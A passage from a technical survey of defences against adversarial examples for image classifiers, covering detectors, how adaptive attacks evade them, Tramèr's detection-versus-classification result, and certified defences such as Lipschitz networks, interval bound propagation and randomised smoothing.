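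Even an accurate detector can raise mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. Suppose a detector flags 95% of attacked inputs and 5% of clean ones, and one input in 1,000 is an attack. Out of a million inputs, it would flag 950 of the 1,000 attacks and 49,950 of the 999,000 clean inputs, so only about 2% of its 50,900 alarms would be real. On a test set with equal numbers of clean and attacked inputs, 95% of the same detector's alarms would be real.

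A false-positive rate of 1% would raise the share of real alarms to 9%. For half the alarms to be real, the rate would have to be below 0.1%. The same arithmetic applies to any filter for rare events, including the safeguard classifiers that screen requests to language models.

### Detectors built into the network

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, argue that attacked inputs must differ statistically from the training data, because the classifier would label them correctly if they came from the same distribution. They supported this with a statistical test that compares two sets of images. On MNIST, the test reliably recognised sets of 50 images attacked with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and sets of 100 attacked with the saliency map attack (JSMA).

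The argument shows that the two distributions differ, but not that a single image can be identified as attacked. It also assumes that attacked images come from one fixed distribution, although an attacker who knows the test can produce images with a different distribution.

To detect single images, Grosse and colleagues add an extra class to the network:

1. Train the network on clean data.
2. Attack the training images.
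3. Train a new network on both sets, two thirds clean and one third attacked, with all the attacked images in the extra class.

The network thus learns for itself which features distinguish attacked images. On MNIST it put at least 99.78% of FGSM images and 83.76% of JSMA images in the extra class, and only 0.5% of clean ones. The method failed to detect attacks on an Android malware classifier, although JSMA had to change an average of 5.8 features per program instead of 2.3. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that later optimisation-based attacks evade their method.

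Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attach a small detector network to an inner layer of a trained classifier. The detector takes that layer's features as input and returns the probability that the image is adversarial. They train only the detector, leaving the classifier's weights fixed. A middle layer worked best against most attacks, because its features are fairly abstract but still have the full spatial resolution.

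Metzen and colleagues suggest that attacks move images slightly away from the region where clean images lie, towards a nearby class boundary. If attacks do this consistently, a small network can learn to recognise the direction. On an even mix of clean and attacked CIFAR-10 images, their detector was right more than 90% of the time for every attack that reduced the classifier's accuracy below 10%. However, a detector trained on large perturbations did badly on small ones. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, reports the same weakness in detector networks of this kind.

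Metzen and colleagues also designed an attack on the classifier and detector together. It moves each pixel in the direction

(1 − σ) · sign(∇ₓL_classifier) + σ · sign(∇ₓL_detector)

where L_detector is high when the detector takes the attacked image for a clean one. With σ = 0.3, a pixel moves by a full step if both signs are positive. If they disagree, it moves by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 of a step in the direction that fools the classifier. Even with a budget of only 1/255, this attack reduced the detector almost to guessing while the classifier's accuracy fell below 30%.

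Adversarial training of the detector on such attacks raised its accuracy to over 70%, which is too low for most uses. At 70% accuracy, for example, the detector might wrongly flag 30% of clean images and miss 30% of attacked ones.

SafetyNet (Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth, 2017) is meant to be harder to attack. Lu, Issaranon and Forsyth expect attacks to produce unusual patterns of activity in a network's late layers. They reason that the input space contains many regions without training images, where training has not controlled the network's output. An attack can reach such a region with a small change to the input, but different neurons then become active. SafetyNet records each neuron's activity at only two or four levels, and a separate classifier compares the resulting code with stored codes.

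Comparing a code with the stored codes gives an attacker almost no gradient unless the code is already close to one of them. Lu and colleagues attacked the network and detector together and counted an attack as successful if the network mislabelled the image and the detector accepted it. On CIFAR-10, 7% to 22% of the attacks succeeded, depending on the method, compared with 2% to 96% against a detector like that of Metzen and colleagues.

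The 96% came from DeepFool, an attack that stops as soon as the label changes, so the network assigns the new label with low confidence. Lu and colleagues therefore also reject images whose second most likely class has more than a quarter of the top class's probability. This reduced the success rates against SafetyNet to between 3% and 10%, but also rejected about 7% of clean images.

Lu and colleagues describe concealing the gradient as highly effective. This is a reason to doubt their figures, because masked gradients have hidden the weaknesses of many other defences. For their attacks on an accessible SafetyNet, they replaced the coarse levels and the comparison with smooth functions, which they admit can differ considerably from the real detector. Backward pass differentiable approximation would probably be a stronger test, because it runs the real detector and uses the smooth functions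 only for the gradient.

### Detectors added from outside

Feature squeezing compares a classifier's predictions for an image and for simplified copies of it, and needs no training. Xu, Evans and Qi (2017), in *Feature Squeezing*, reason that images contain more detail than a classifier needs, and that attackers exploit the extra detail. For example, if squeezing reduces each MNIST pixel to black or white, a change of 0.3 to a black pixel disappears. Squeezing should therefore hardly change the prediction for a clean digit, but should return an attacked digit to its original class.

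Xu and colleagues combined several squeezers and tested them with eleven attacks that were not adapted to the defence. They report detection rates of 98% on MNIST and 85% on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with false-positive rates of about 5%. *Feature Squeezing Mitigates and Detects Carlini/Wagner Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports detection rates of 98.80% on MNIST and 87.50% on CIFAR-10 for the Carlini-Wagner attacks alone.

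Those attacks look for the smallest change that works, so their results lie just across the class boundary, and squeezing easily moves them back. An image further across the boundary can keep its wrong label after squeezing, so the predictions before and after squeezing agree. *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength* (2018) reports that existing attacks with stronger settings got past the combined detector with little visible distortion.

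Feinman and colleagues proposed two detectors, which Carlini and Wagner describe in detail. The density detector reads the last hidden layer, where a network represents what an image shows in fairly abstract terms. An attacked cat that the network labels "dog" should still look unlike real dogs there. For an image x with the assigned label t, the detector computes

K(x) = (1/n) · Σ exp(−‖h(x) − h(s)‖² / σ²)

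where h is the output of the layer and the sum covers the n training images s with label t. A very similar training image adds almost 1 to the sum, and a very different one adds almost nothing. The detector flags x if K(x) is low.

The uncertainty detector uses dropout, which switches off neurons at random. It runs the network many times with different neurons switched off and measures how much the output probabilities vary:

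U(x) = average of ‖F(x)‖² − ‖average of F(x)‖²

A clean image should keep its label whichever neurons are off, while an attacked image may not. If a two-class network returns (1, 0) every time, U is 1 − 1 = 0. If it returns (1, 0) half the time and (0, 1) the other half, the average output is (0.5, 0.5) and U is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Carlini and Wagner used a threshold of 0.02 on MNIST.

*Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018) uses a different signal, the number of dimensions the data seem to have around an image. This can be estimated from how quickly the number of neighbours grows as the radius around the image increases. If the points are evenly spread, doubling the radius quadruples the number of neighbours on a flat surface and multiplies it by eight in three-dimensional space. Clean images should lie near surfaces with relatively few dimensions. An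 attack can move an image off such a surface in many directions, so the attacked image's estimated dimension should be higher.

The detector computes this measure at every layer and passes the results to a simple classifier trained on clean, noisy and attacked images (Alkhowaiter, Kholidy and colleagues, 2023, *Adversarial-Aware Deep Learning System*). A related detector by Lee and colleagues measures how far an image's features lie from those typical of each class.

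Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, found that this measure was ineffective against transfer attacks, which use adversarial examples generated on a different network. It was also the detection measure among the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke in 2018.

### Ten detectors re-examined

Carlini and Wagner's 2017 study covers ten detection methods from seven papers, including those of Grosse, Metzen and Feinman and their colleagues. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10 and considered three levels of attacker knowledge:

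- **Zero knowledge.** The attacker does not know that there is a detector and attacks only the classifier.
- **Limited knowledge.** The attacker knows the type of detector and how the defender trained it, but has neither its weights nor the exact training data. They attack a copy of their own and transfer the results.
- **Perfect knowledge.** The attacker also has the detector's weights.

When the detector is itself a neural network, an attacker can merge it with the classifier into a single function with one extra class, "adversarial". Suppose the classifier's highest logit is 8, for "dog", and the detector's output D is positive when it classifies the image as adversarial. The extra class gets the logit (D + 1) · 8. If D = 0.5, this logit is 12 and the merged function outputs "adversarial"; if D = −0.5, it is 4 and the output is "dog". To succeed, an ordinary targeted attack on the merged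 function has to fool both networks.

In the table, "larger changes" means that the average l2 distance from the original image is greater than an attack on the undefended network needs. A dash means the study gives no separate result.

| Detector | Zero knowledge | Perfect knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Extra class | MNIST: 98.5% detected. CIFAR-10: 70%, with 40% false positives | All attacks succeed, with changes 10% larger on MNIST |
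| Separate network that reads the image | MNIST: 98% detected. CIFAR-10: 70%, with 40% false positives | All attacks succeed, with changes about 10% larger on MNIST |
| Subnetwork on an inner layer | CIFAR-10: 81% detected, with 28% false positives | Defeated with changes 34% larger |
| Principal components of the image | Works on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Defeated |
| Classifier limited to the main principal components | – | Less robust than an ordinary convolutional network |
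| Principal components of inner layers | MNIST: 62% detected, with 37% false positives. CIFAR-10: 56%, with 40% | – |
| Statistical test on sets of images | Fails with 100 MNIST images or 10,000 CIFAR-10 images | – |
| Density | Works on MNIST, not on CIFAR-10 | Defeated on MNIST with changes 86% larger |
| Uncertainty under dropout | MNIST: 75% detected. CIFAR-10: 95% | 98% of attacks succeed, with changes 80% larger on MNIST and five times as large on CIFAR-10 |
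| Blurring | 80% of low-confidence attacks lose their effect | Defeated without larger changes |

Six of the ten methods were much less effective than their designers believed, even against an attacker who did not know about them. The designers had mostly tested with weak attacks. The subnetwork on an inner layer, for instance, detected 99% of FGSM and JSMA images. However, Carlini and Wagner found it very difficult to train, and they had to rebuild seven of the ten methods because the code was not public. The subnetwork's designers might therefore have achieved a somewhat better zero-knowledge result.

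Secrecy did not help much either. Limited-knowledge attacks on the extra-class defence succeeded 98% of the time, the same rate as transfer attacks on an undefended network, with changes only 4% larger.

One of the signals depended on a quirk of the MNIST dataset. Principal component analysis describes images as combinations of patterns, ordered by how much they vary across the data. Attacked MNIST digits contained far more of the patterns that vary least than clean digits did, because the attack had slightly changed the border pixels, which are nearly always black in MNIST. An attacker can avoid this signal by leaving the border unchanged. On CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no such border, clean and attacked images showed no detectable difference.

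The density detector failed on CIFAR-10 because the attacked image had a higher density score than the original in 80% of cases. In those cases, the network represented the attacked image as more typical of the wrong class than the original was of the right class.

The detector based on uncertainty under dropout did best. Attacking the merged function failed, as the detector still caught 60% of the attacked images. Carlini and Wagner then attacked many fixed versions of the network at once, each with different neurons switched off, and succeeded on 98% of the images. The average change on CIFAR-10 was 1.1, more than twice the customary l2 budget of 0.5, so the detector would have seemed somewhat robust in a test at that budget. Carlini and Wagner instead judged changes by whether people could see them, and on CIFAR-10 people could not. Even so, they call this detector the only one of the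 ten that they did not break completely.

They conclude that no known intrinsic property distinguishes attacked images from clean ones. The ten failures undermine the statistical argument of Grosse and colleagues, though they do not prove that no such property exists. The differences the designers had found were specific to particular attacks or datasets, and an attacker who knew about them could avoid them.

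### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a more general reason for doubt. He calls a detector robust on an image x at distance ε if it accepts x itself with the right label, and either rejects or correctly labels every input within ε of x. He proves that anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance ε/2.

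The classifier receives an input x̂, which may be an attacked version of x. If the detector accepts x̂, the classifier returns the detector's label. Otherwise it searches within ε/2 of x̂ for an input x′ that the detector accepts, and returns the label of x′. If no such input exists, it guesses the label.

Suppose the detector is robust on x at distance ε, and the attacker has moved x by at most ε/2. The proof has three steps:

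1. If the detector accepts x̂, the label is right, because x̂ is within ε of x.
2. If the detector rejects x̂, there is something to find, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the detector accepts it.
3. Any accepted x′ that the search finds is at most ε/2 from x̂, which is at most ε/2 from x. So x′ is within ε of x, and its label is right.

The classifier does not need to find x or identify the nearest accepted input. A single-pixel example shows why the budget has to be halved. If x is 100 and ε = 8, every accepted value from 92 to 108 has the right label. If the attacker moves the pixel to 104, the search covers 100 to 108, so any accepted value it finds has the right label. If the attacker moves it to 106, the search covers 102 to 110 and may find an accepted value of 109 with a wrong label.

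Tramèr compares this to error-correcting codes. If a sender transmits each bit three times, as 000 or 111, the receiver can detect up to two errors, because it takes three to turn one code word into the other. But the receiver can correct only one error, by choosing the nearer code word.

The classifier is too slow to use because the search has no efficient general solution. With ε/2 = 4/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take nine values, which gives about 10²⁹³¹ candidates. A gradient search may find an accepted input quickly, but it is not guaranteed to, and the proof requires the search to succeed whenever such an input exists.

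The reverse also holds. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a slow detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects an input if the classifier gives a different label to any other input within ε/2 of it. Suppose the detector accepts an attacked image x̂ within ε of x. Then every input within ε/2 of x̂ has the same label as x̂. This includes the midpoint between x and x̂, which the classifier labels correctly because it is also within ε/2 of x. The label of x̂ is therefore correct too.

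This detector rejects or mislabels every clean image on which the classifier is not robust. If the best CIFAR-10 classifier really has 75% robust accuracy at 8/255, the construction gives a detector with 75% robust accuracy at 16/255. But the detector would fail on the other 25% of images even without an attack.

### What published detectors implied

Tramèr used the theorem to compare detectors' claims with the best robust classifiers. Where designers reported only error rates, he subtracted the false-positive rate, the share of missed attacks and the classifier's ordinary error rate from 100%. For one detector by Raghuram and colleagues, these rates were 20%, 19% and 5% on CIFAR-10, for changes with an l2 length of up to 4, which gives a robust accuracy with rejection of at least 56%. This implies that a slow classifier exists with 56% robust accuracy for changes of up to 2, where the best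 known classifier had 10%.

Of 14 published detectors, 12 implied a classifier more robust than any known at the time. The table includes several of those described above:

| Detector | Dataset and budget | Robust accuracy with rejection | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra class | MNIST, l-infinity 0.5 | At least 98% | 94% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | MNIST, l2 4.2 | At least 99% | 72% |
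| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10, l2 2.7 | At least 43% | 36% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10, l-infinity 20/255 | At least 81% | 59% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet, l2 1.0 | At least 67% | 54% |

Raghuram and colleagues also tested their detector on MNIST with an l2 budget of 8.9, which is more than the average distance between a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker with that budget can often replace a 3 with a genuine 8, which no detector could recognise as an attack.

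Many of the designers had tested only fixed attacks, but Tramèr treats their results as claims about every attack within the budget. Some designers would not have claimed that much. His comparison therefore shows that these figures are weak evidence about the worst case, not that 12 groups made false claims.

Tramèr admits that nobody can rule out a very slow classifier being as robust as these detectors imply. But the construction uses the trained detector as it is and adds only computation at test time. Robust classifiers seem to be limited by a lack of data, and there is no known way to make up for that with slower classification. Results from purifiers support his argument, since DiffPure uses far more computation on each image than an adversarially trained network and is still less robust.

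Detectors and classifiers with proven accuracy closely fit the predicted relation. The best proven accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 39% for a classifier at a perturbation size of 4/255 and 37% for a detector at 8/255. Being able to reject inputs therefore seems to let a defence withstand perturbations about twice as large with similar accuracy. This applies only when perturbation size is measured as a distance, so it does not cover adversarial patches, which researchers usually measure by the number of adjacent pixels.

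Newer detectors can still depend on the attacker not knowing how they work. Alkhowaiter and colleagues check a neural network's label against a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees. On CIFAR-100, the forest lists its 22 most likely classes, and the system flags the image if the network's label is not among them. The forest's accuracy hardly changed under four attacks designed for neural networks, but Alkhowaiter and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know the detection method.

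An attacker who knew about the forest could choose a wrong class from its list and direct the attack on the network at that class. Since the perturbation hardly affects the forest, the class should stay on the list and the system would accept the image. Decision trees can also be attacked themselves, and in 2017 Grosse and colleagues had already used adversarial examples made for them. The forest also causes false alarms, because its list contains the right class for only about 77% of clean images.

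### When rejection is enough

Rejection can still be useful despite Tramèr's result on how hard robust detection is. Metzen and colleagues suggest that a face recognition system could ask a person to check someone's identity when it suspects an attack. Suppose an airport gate screens 10,000 travellers a day, ten of whom present altered images, and its detector has the 95% and 5% rates of the earlier example. Officers would have to check about 510 people, 98% of them honest. These false alarms hardly matter here, because each check takes little time and together the checks would stop nine or ten attackers.

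Xu and colleagues give the example of an autonomous drone that returns to base when it detects an attack. At their reported 5% false-positive rate, a drone that checks one image per second would get a false alarm every 20 seconds on average. It would need a far lower rate, or a rule that requires several alarms in a row before it turns back.

An online service can count each account's alarms instead of rejecting single images. Xu and colleagues point out that an attacker may need many attempts, and that an operator who notices the failed ones can block the account. With the same rates, an honest user who sends 200 images causes about ten alarms and an attacker who sends 200 causes about 190, a clear difference even though most single alarms are false. But this works only if the detector flags the attempts, and an attacker who prepares the images on a substitute model may need to send only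 one.

Rejection also lets an attacker stop a service by altering its inputs. A detector that rejects every altered image and handles clean ones correctly is perfectly robust by Tramèr's definition, but can still be attacked this way. At an airport gate the attack causes a queue, while a car that can no longer use its camera has to be able to stop safely without it.

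## Defences with a mathematical guarantee

Many of the defences described so far seemed robust but failed against better-designed attacks. A certified defence comes with a proof that, for a particular image, no change within a stated distance, called the certified radius, alters the classifier's label. The proof covers every attack within that radius, including those not yet invented. Some certified defences change the network, and others add something to a trained classifier.

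### What a certificate proves

Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, and certificates give a lower bound. Suppose that, out of 1,000 test images, a network correctly labels 600 on which all known attacks fail, and the defender can certify 450 of these. The network's robust accuracy is then between 45% and 60%. Better attacks and better proofs can narrow this range, but the lower bound cannot exceed the upper one. If an attack within the certified radius succeeds on a certified image, the proof or the program contains a mistake.

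For the two-input classifier from the first section, a straight line separates the labels. The distance from the input (0.5, 0.2) to this line is the score divided by the length of the weight vector, 0.8/√5, or about 0.36. This distance is also the length of the smallest adversarial change, so the certificate could not be larger.

Deep networks have no such formula, and the exact distance is too hard to compute for large ones. According to *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), most current methods are therefore conservative: they either prove there is no adversarial example or give no answer, so an image without a certificate may still be robust.

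A certificate shows that a label is stable, but not that it is correct. If a network labels a cat as a dog, a certificate can guarantee that it will give the same wrong label to every image within the certified radius. Certified accuracy therefore counts only the test images that the network labels correctly and the defender can certify at the chosen radius.

These tests start from clean images, but a deployed classifier receives images that may already have been attacked. If the certified radius of a received image is at least the attacker's budget, the clean original must have the same label. But suppose a clean image has a certified radius of 0.7 and an attacker moves it by 0.5. The label stays the same, but the radius around the attacked image may be only 0.2. That is less than the attacker's budget, so the operator cannot prove that the label is unchanged.

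### Limiting how far a change can spread

One way to obtain certificates is to limit the network's Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which the network can stretch a distance. If F(x) is the list of logits for the input x, then

‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ L · ‖δ‖₂

Let M be the margin, the highest logit minus the second highest. To change the label, an attacker has to close a gap of at least M between the top class and some other class. The shortest way is to lower the top logit by M/2 and raise the other by M/2, which changes the logits by a distance of √(M²/4 + M²/4) = M/√2. The input has to move at least 1/L times as far, so the certified radius is

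R = M / (√2 · L)

If the margin M and the constant L are both 1, the radius is 0.71. On a CIFAR-10 image, this covers a change of 0.71 to a single value, or of about 3.3/255 to all 3,072 values. Multiplying all the logits by 100, which can defeat an attack that uses cross-entropy, does not change the certificate because M and L both grow 100-fold.

*Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) notes that computing L exactly is NP-hard, so designers multiply the constants of the individual layers to get an upper bound on L. For a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix, the constant is the largest factor by which the matrix can lengthen any vector. If each of ten layers can double a distance, the bound is 1,024, and a margin of 1 gives a radius of only 0.0007. The true constant is usually much smaller than the bound, because no single change is likely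 to get the maximum stretch from every layer.

Parseval networks, which Akhtar and Mian list among the modified networks, are an early attempt to keep every layer's constant near 1. Their designers, Cisse and colleagues, added a penalty for each weight matrix W:

(β/2) · ‖WᵀW − I‖²

Here I is the identity matrix and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is zero when W is orthogonal, meaning that W leaves the length of every vector unchanged. Reducing the penalty to zero after each weight update would take too long, so the training algorithm takes only a few steps towards zero. As Brau and colleagues point out, the matrices are then only close to orthogonal, and L is no longer strictly limited. If 30 layers each have a constant of 1.05, the product is 4.3, and the provable radius is less than a quarter of what the design intended.

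Later designs enforce the limit exactly. In one, the training algorithm adjusts an unrestricted matrix θ, but the layer uses the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ, which is orthogonal for any θ. Such conversions slow training. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids them by moving the weights directly from one orthogonal matrix to another. It approximates each small move with a few matrix multiplications and removes the accumulated error once per epoch.

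Hu and colleagues also replace convolutions with shifts, which move some of the features one position sideways, up or down. They prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if it is a shift, possibly with the signs reversed. Their largest network has two billion weights, while most earlier certified networks of this kind had at most 32 million. Transformers are harder to certify because standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

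A small Lipschitz constant L gives a useful guarantee only if the margin M is also large. Designers therefore use losses such as max(0, √2 · L · ε − M), with M measured from the correct class, which falls to zero once the image has a certified radius of at least ε. A large margin is not enough by itself either. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image on which an ordinary network has a margin of 10.2 but loses all of it within a distance of about 0.07, while a Lipschitz-constrained network has a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image.

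### Training on bounds

Instead of limiting the stretch everywhere, a defender can calculate which outputs are possible around one image. Interval bound propagation does this one layer at a time. It starts with a range for every input value, from x − ε to x + ε, which is exactly an l-infinity budget. For a layer with weights W and bias b, a range with centre μ and half-width r becomes a range with

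centre Wμ + b and half-width |W| · r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. For an activation function such as ReLU, the method applies the function to both ends of the range. If the correct class's logit stays above every other logit throughout the final ranges, no attack within the budget can succeed.

With ε = 0.1, the two-input classifier's score lies in an interval with centre 0.8 and half-width 0.1 × (2 + 1) = 0.3. The score stays between 0.5 and 1.1, so the label cannot change.

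With more layers, the ranges become too wide because the method treats each neuron as if it could vary independently. Suppose two neurons both compute x₁ + x₂, and the score is the first minus the second plus 0.1, so it is always 0.1. With ε = 0.1, each neuron has a range from 0.5 to 0.9, so the computed range for the score is −0.3 to 0.5, and the method cannot certify the label.

Convex relaxation, which Wong and Kolter used in a well-known certified defence of 2018, tracks how neurons depend on the same inputs. In this example it finds the exact score. When a ReLU's input may be negative or positive, the method approximates the ReLU with straight lines. If the input lies between −1 and 2, for example, an interval allows any output from 0 to 2, while the relaxation allows only outputs from 0 to 0.67 when the input is 0. The true output there is 0, so the relaxation is still loose. The certificate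 is still valid, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, because the relaxed set contains every output that the network can produce.

Both methods train the network on the worst output that the bounds allow, instead of the worst example an attack has found. Training then favours weights for which the bounds are tight. This can restrict the network severely. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, quote Wong and colleagues' own observation that many of their filters and weights became exactly zero.

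*Position* (2025) describes interval bounds as more general and convex relaxation as usually tighter. Intervals have nevertheless become the standard choice for training, and *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) places them at the core of all recent leading methods. Computing an interval's centre and half-width takes only about twice as much work as an ordinary pass through the network. Some newer methods combine certified and adversarial training. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026), for instance, uses adversarially trained networks as teachers.

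Proven accuracy for l-infinity budgets has been low, as with the 39% at 4/255 that Tramèr cited for CIFAR-10 in 2021.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing needs no knowledge of the network's inner workings. It adds random noise to many copies of an image and returns the label that the classifier gives most often. Earlier groups had proved guarantees for this method, and Cohen and colleagues proved the largest guarantee possible. Their procedure for one image has four steps:

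1. Choose a noise level σ, add noise to 100 copies of the image, and note which class the classifier returns most often.
2. Add noise to 100,000 new copies and count how often the classifier returns that class.
3. From the count, compute a lower bound p on the class's true probability, with 99.9% confidence. If p is not above one half, abstain.
4. Otherwise, return the class with the certified l2 radius R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

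Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For p = 0.9 it is 1.28, so with σ = 0.5 the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The bound p is slightly lower than the observed share of votes, so the class needs about 90,300 of the 100,000 votes for p to reach 0.9.

The proof considers the worst possible classifier that is consistent with this vote. Its boundary is flat and lies at right angles to the attacker's change, so every bit of the change moves noisy copies towards the wrong side. A change of length d lowers the top class's probability from 0.9 to

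Φ(1.28 − d/σ)

For the worst classifier, the class's share of the vote is still 74% at d = 0.32 and falls to 50% at d = 0.64, where the class can lose its majority. No classifier with the same vote at d = 0 can do worse, however complicated it is. A larger radius cannot be guaranteed without further information about the classifier, because the worst one would fail just beyond 0.64.

Cohen and colleagues count votes from only 100,000 copies, which limits the radius further. Even if all the votes agree, p is only about 0.99993, which gives a radius of 3.8σ. Larger radii therefore need more noise, which makes images harder to recognise. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 67%. At a radius of 3, with four times as much noise, they certified 12%, with a clean accuracy of 44%.

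Smoothing is an augmented-network defence, because the noise and the vote are outside the classifier. But an ordinary classifier does badly on noisy images, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noisy copies. This also modifies the training data, and it removes the main advantage of an add-on, that the owner doesn't have to retrain anything.

### A diffusion model in front of an unchanged classifier

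Denoised smoothing restores this advantage by passing the noisy image through a denoiser before classifying it. Salman and colleagues introduced the method in 2020, trained special denoisers for it, and certified 33% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.5. In *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues certified 71.1% at the same radius using a publicly available diffusion model, without training anything.

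The defender only has to adjust the noisy image to suit the diffusion model, which, as in DiffPure, takes an image multiplied by √α and mixed with noise. The defender finds the time step at which (1 − α)/α = σ², multiplies the noisy image by √α, and runs the diffusion model once to estimate the clean image. The unchanged classifier then labels the estimate. The defender repeats these steps for every copy and calculates the radius as before.

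Unlike DiffPure, this defence comes with a certificate. The proof makes no assumptions about how a noisy input is turned into a label, so the certificate holds even if the denoiser works badly or gradients are hidden. A poor denoiser leads to more wrong votes, which reduces the certified radius or makes the defence abstain.

Carlini and colleagues found that a single denoising step worked better than the usual long sequence. At high noise levels, the long sequence adds realistic details that were not in the original and may belong to another class, while the single step gives a blurred but mostly faithful picture. The fresh noise added at each step probably caused the problem, because a sequence without it did better than the single step. With one CIFAR-10 classifier and σ = 0.5, the sequence without fresh noise raised accuracy on denoised images from 64.0% to 73.0%, but required 35 runs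 of the diffusion model per copy.

They also investigated why diffusion models outperform purpose-built denoisers. At σ = 0.5, accuracy was 60.1% with a model trained only on that noise level and 72.3% with one trained on the full range, so training on other noise levels helps.

### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The table gives leading published results for the l2 norm, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The smoothed ensembles are by Yang and colleagues, whose figures Carlini and colleagues include in their comparison.

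| Dataset | l2 radius | Defence | Certified accuracy | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 (36/255) | Lipschitz network (Hu and colleagues) | 81.7% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | Denoised smoothing (Carlini and colleagues) | 79.3% | 91.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.28 (72/255) | Lipschitz network (Hu and colleagues) | 68.6% | 92.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 (108/255) | Lipschitz network (Hu and colleagues) | 55.8% | 92.7% |
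| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | Denoised smoothing (Carlini and colleagues) | 65.5% | 91.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | Smoothed ensemble | 39.8% | 56.1% |
| ImageNet | 0.14 (36/255) | Lipschitz network (Hu and colleagues) | 41.2% | 57.0% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | Denoised smoothing (Carlini and colleagues) | 71.1% | 82.8% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | Lipschitz network (Hu and colleagues) | 22.4% | 41.0% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | Denoised smoothing (Carlini and colleagues) | 54.3% | 77.1% |
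| ImageNet | 3.0 | Smoothed ensemble | 23.4% | 49.8% |

For the CIFAR-10 rows, Carlini and colleagues fine-tuned the classifier on denoised images. Without fine-tuning, the certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 63.0%. Newer work on smoothing may have improved on these results. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) varies the noise level between images and reports strong results across different radii. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier to cope with the denoiser's errors and reports gains over plain denoised smoothing.

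Smoothing achieves much higher certified accuracy than Lipschitz networks, especially on ImageNet. Additional data explains only part of the gap. Carlini and colleagues used classifiers first trained on larger image collections, but with a denoiser and a classifier trained only on CIFAR-10, they still reached a certified accuracy of 76.7% at a radius of 0.25. Hu and colleagues' best network trained without generated images reached 59.2% at a radius of 0.28.

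On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5, the best certified accuracy in the table is about 22 points below *RobustBench*'s leading uncertified score of 87.28%. The two scores come from different networks, so the gap does not measure how many robust images the proof fails to certify. On ImageNet, the leading uncertified scores use the l-infinity norm, so they cannot be compared directly with the certified ones.

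### Small radii in a single norm

The radii in the table are small. Cohen and colleagues illustrate a radius of 1 as changing 100 pixels by 25 each (on the scale from 0 to 255), or 1,000 pixels by 8 each. The usual l-infinity budget for ImageNet, 4/255, allows all 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 image to change by that amount. Such a change has an l2 length of about 6.1, twice the largest radius in the table.

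A certificate for one norm implies one for another, but usually with a much smaller radius. An l2 radius of 0.5 on CIFAR-10 guarantees robustness to l-infinity changes of 0.5/√3,072, or about 2.3/255. According to *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026), such conversions have given leading l-infinity results. They become less useful as images get larger. On ImageNet, an l2 radius of 1 converts to only 0.66/255, which is less than the smallest possible change to a pixel value in a stored image.

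### Computing time and confidence

A Lipschitz network computes the label and the radius in one forward pass, while smoothing needs thousands of passes. Carlini and colleagues' system for CIFAR-10 processes 825 images per second on a data-centre chip, so it takes about two minutes to process 100,000 noisy copies of one image.

A defender who needs only the label can use fewer copies. With 100 copies, Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier took 0.15 seconds, compared with 110 seconds for a full certificate, but it abstained on 12% of clean images. An attacker can also make it abstain with a change within the certified radius that leaves the vote nearly tied.

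Smoothing's guarantee also holds only with a stated confidence. At 99.9%, up to ten certificates in 10,000 could be wrong on average. Hu and colleagues consider this unsuitable where security is critical, and add that higher confidence needs many more noisy copies. The need for more copies seems overstated. For a class with 90,300 of 100,000 votes and σ = 0.5, reducing the chance of error from one in a thousand to one in a million lowers the radius only from about 0.641 to 0.637. Cohen and colleagues also found that certified accuracy depended little on the confidence level.

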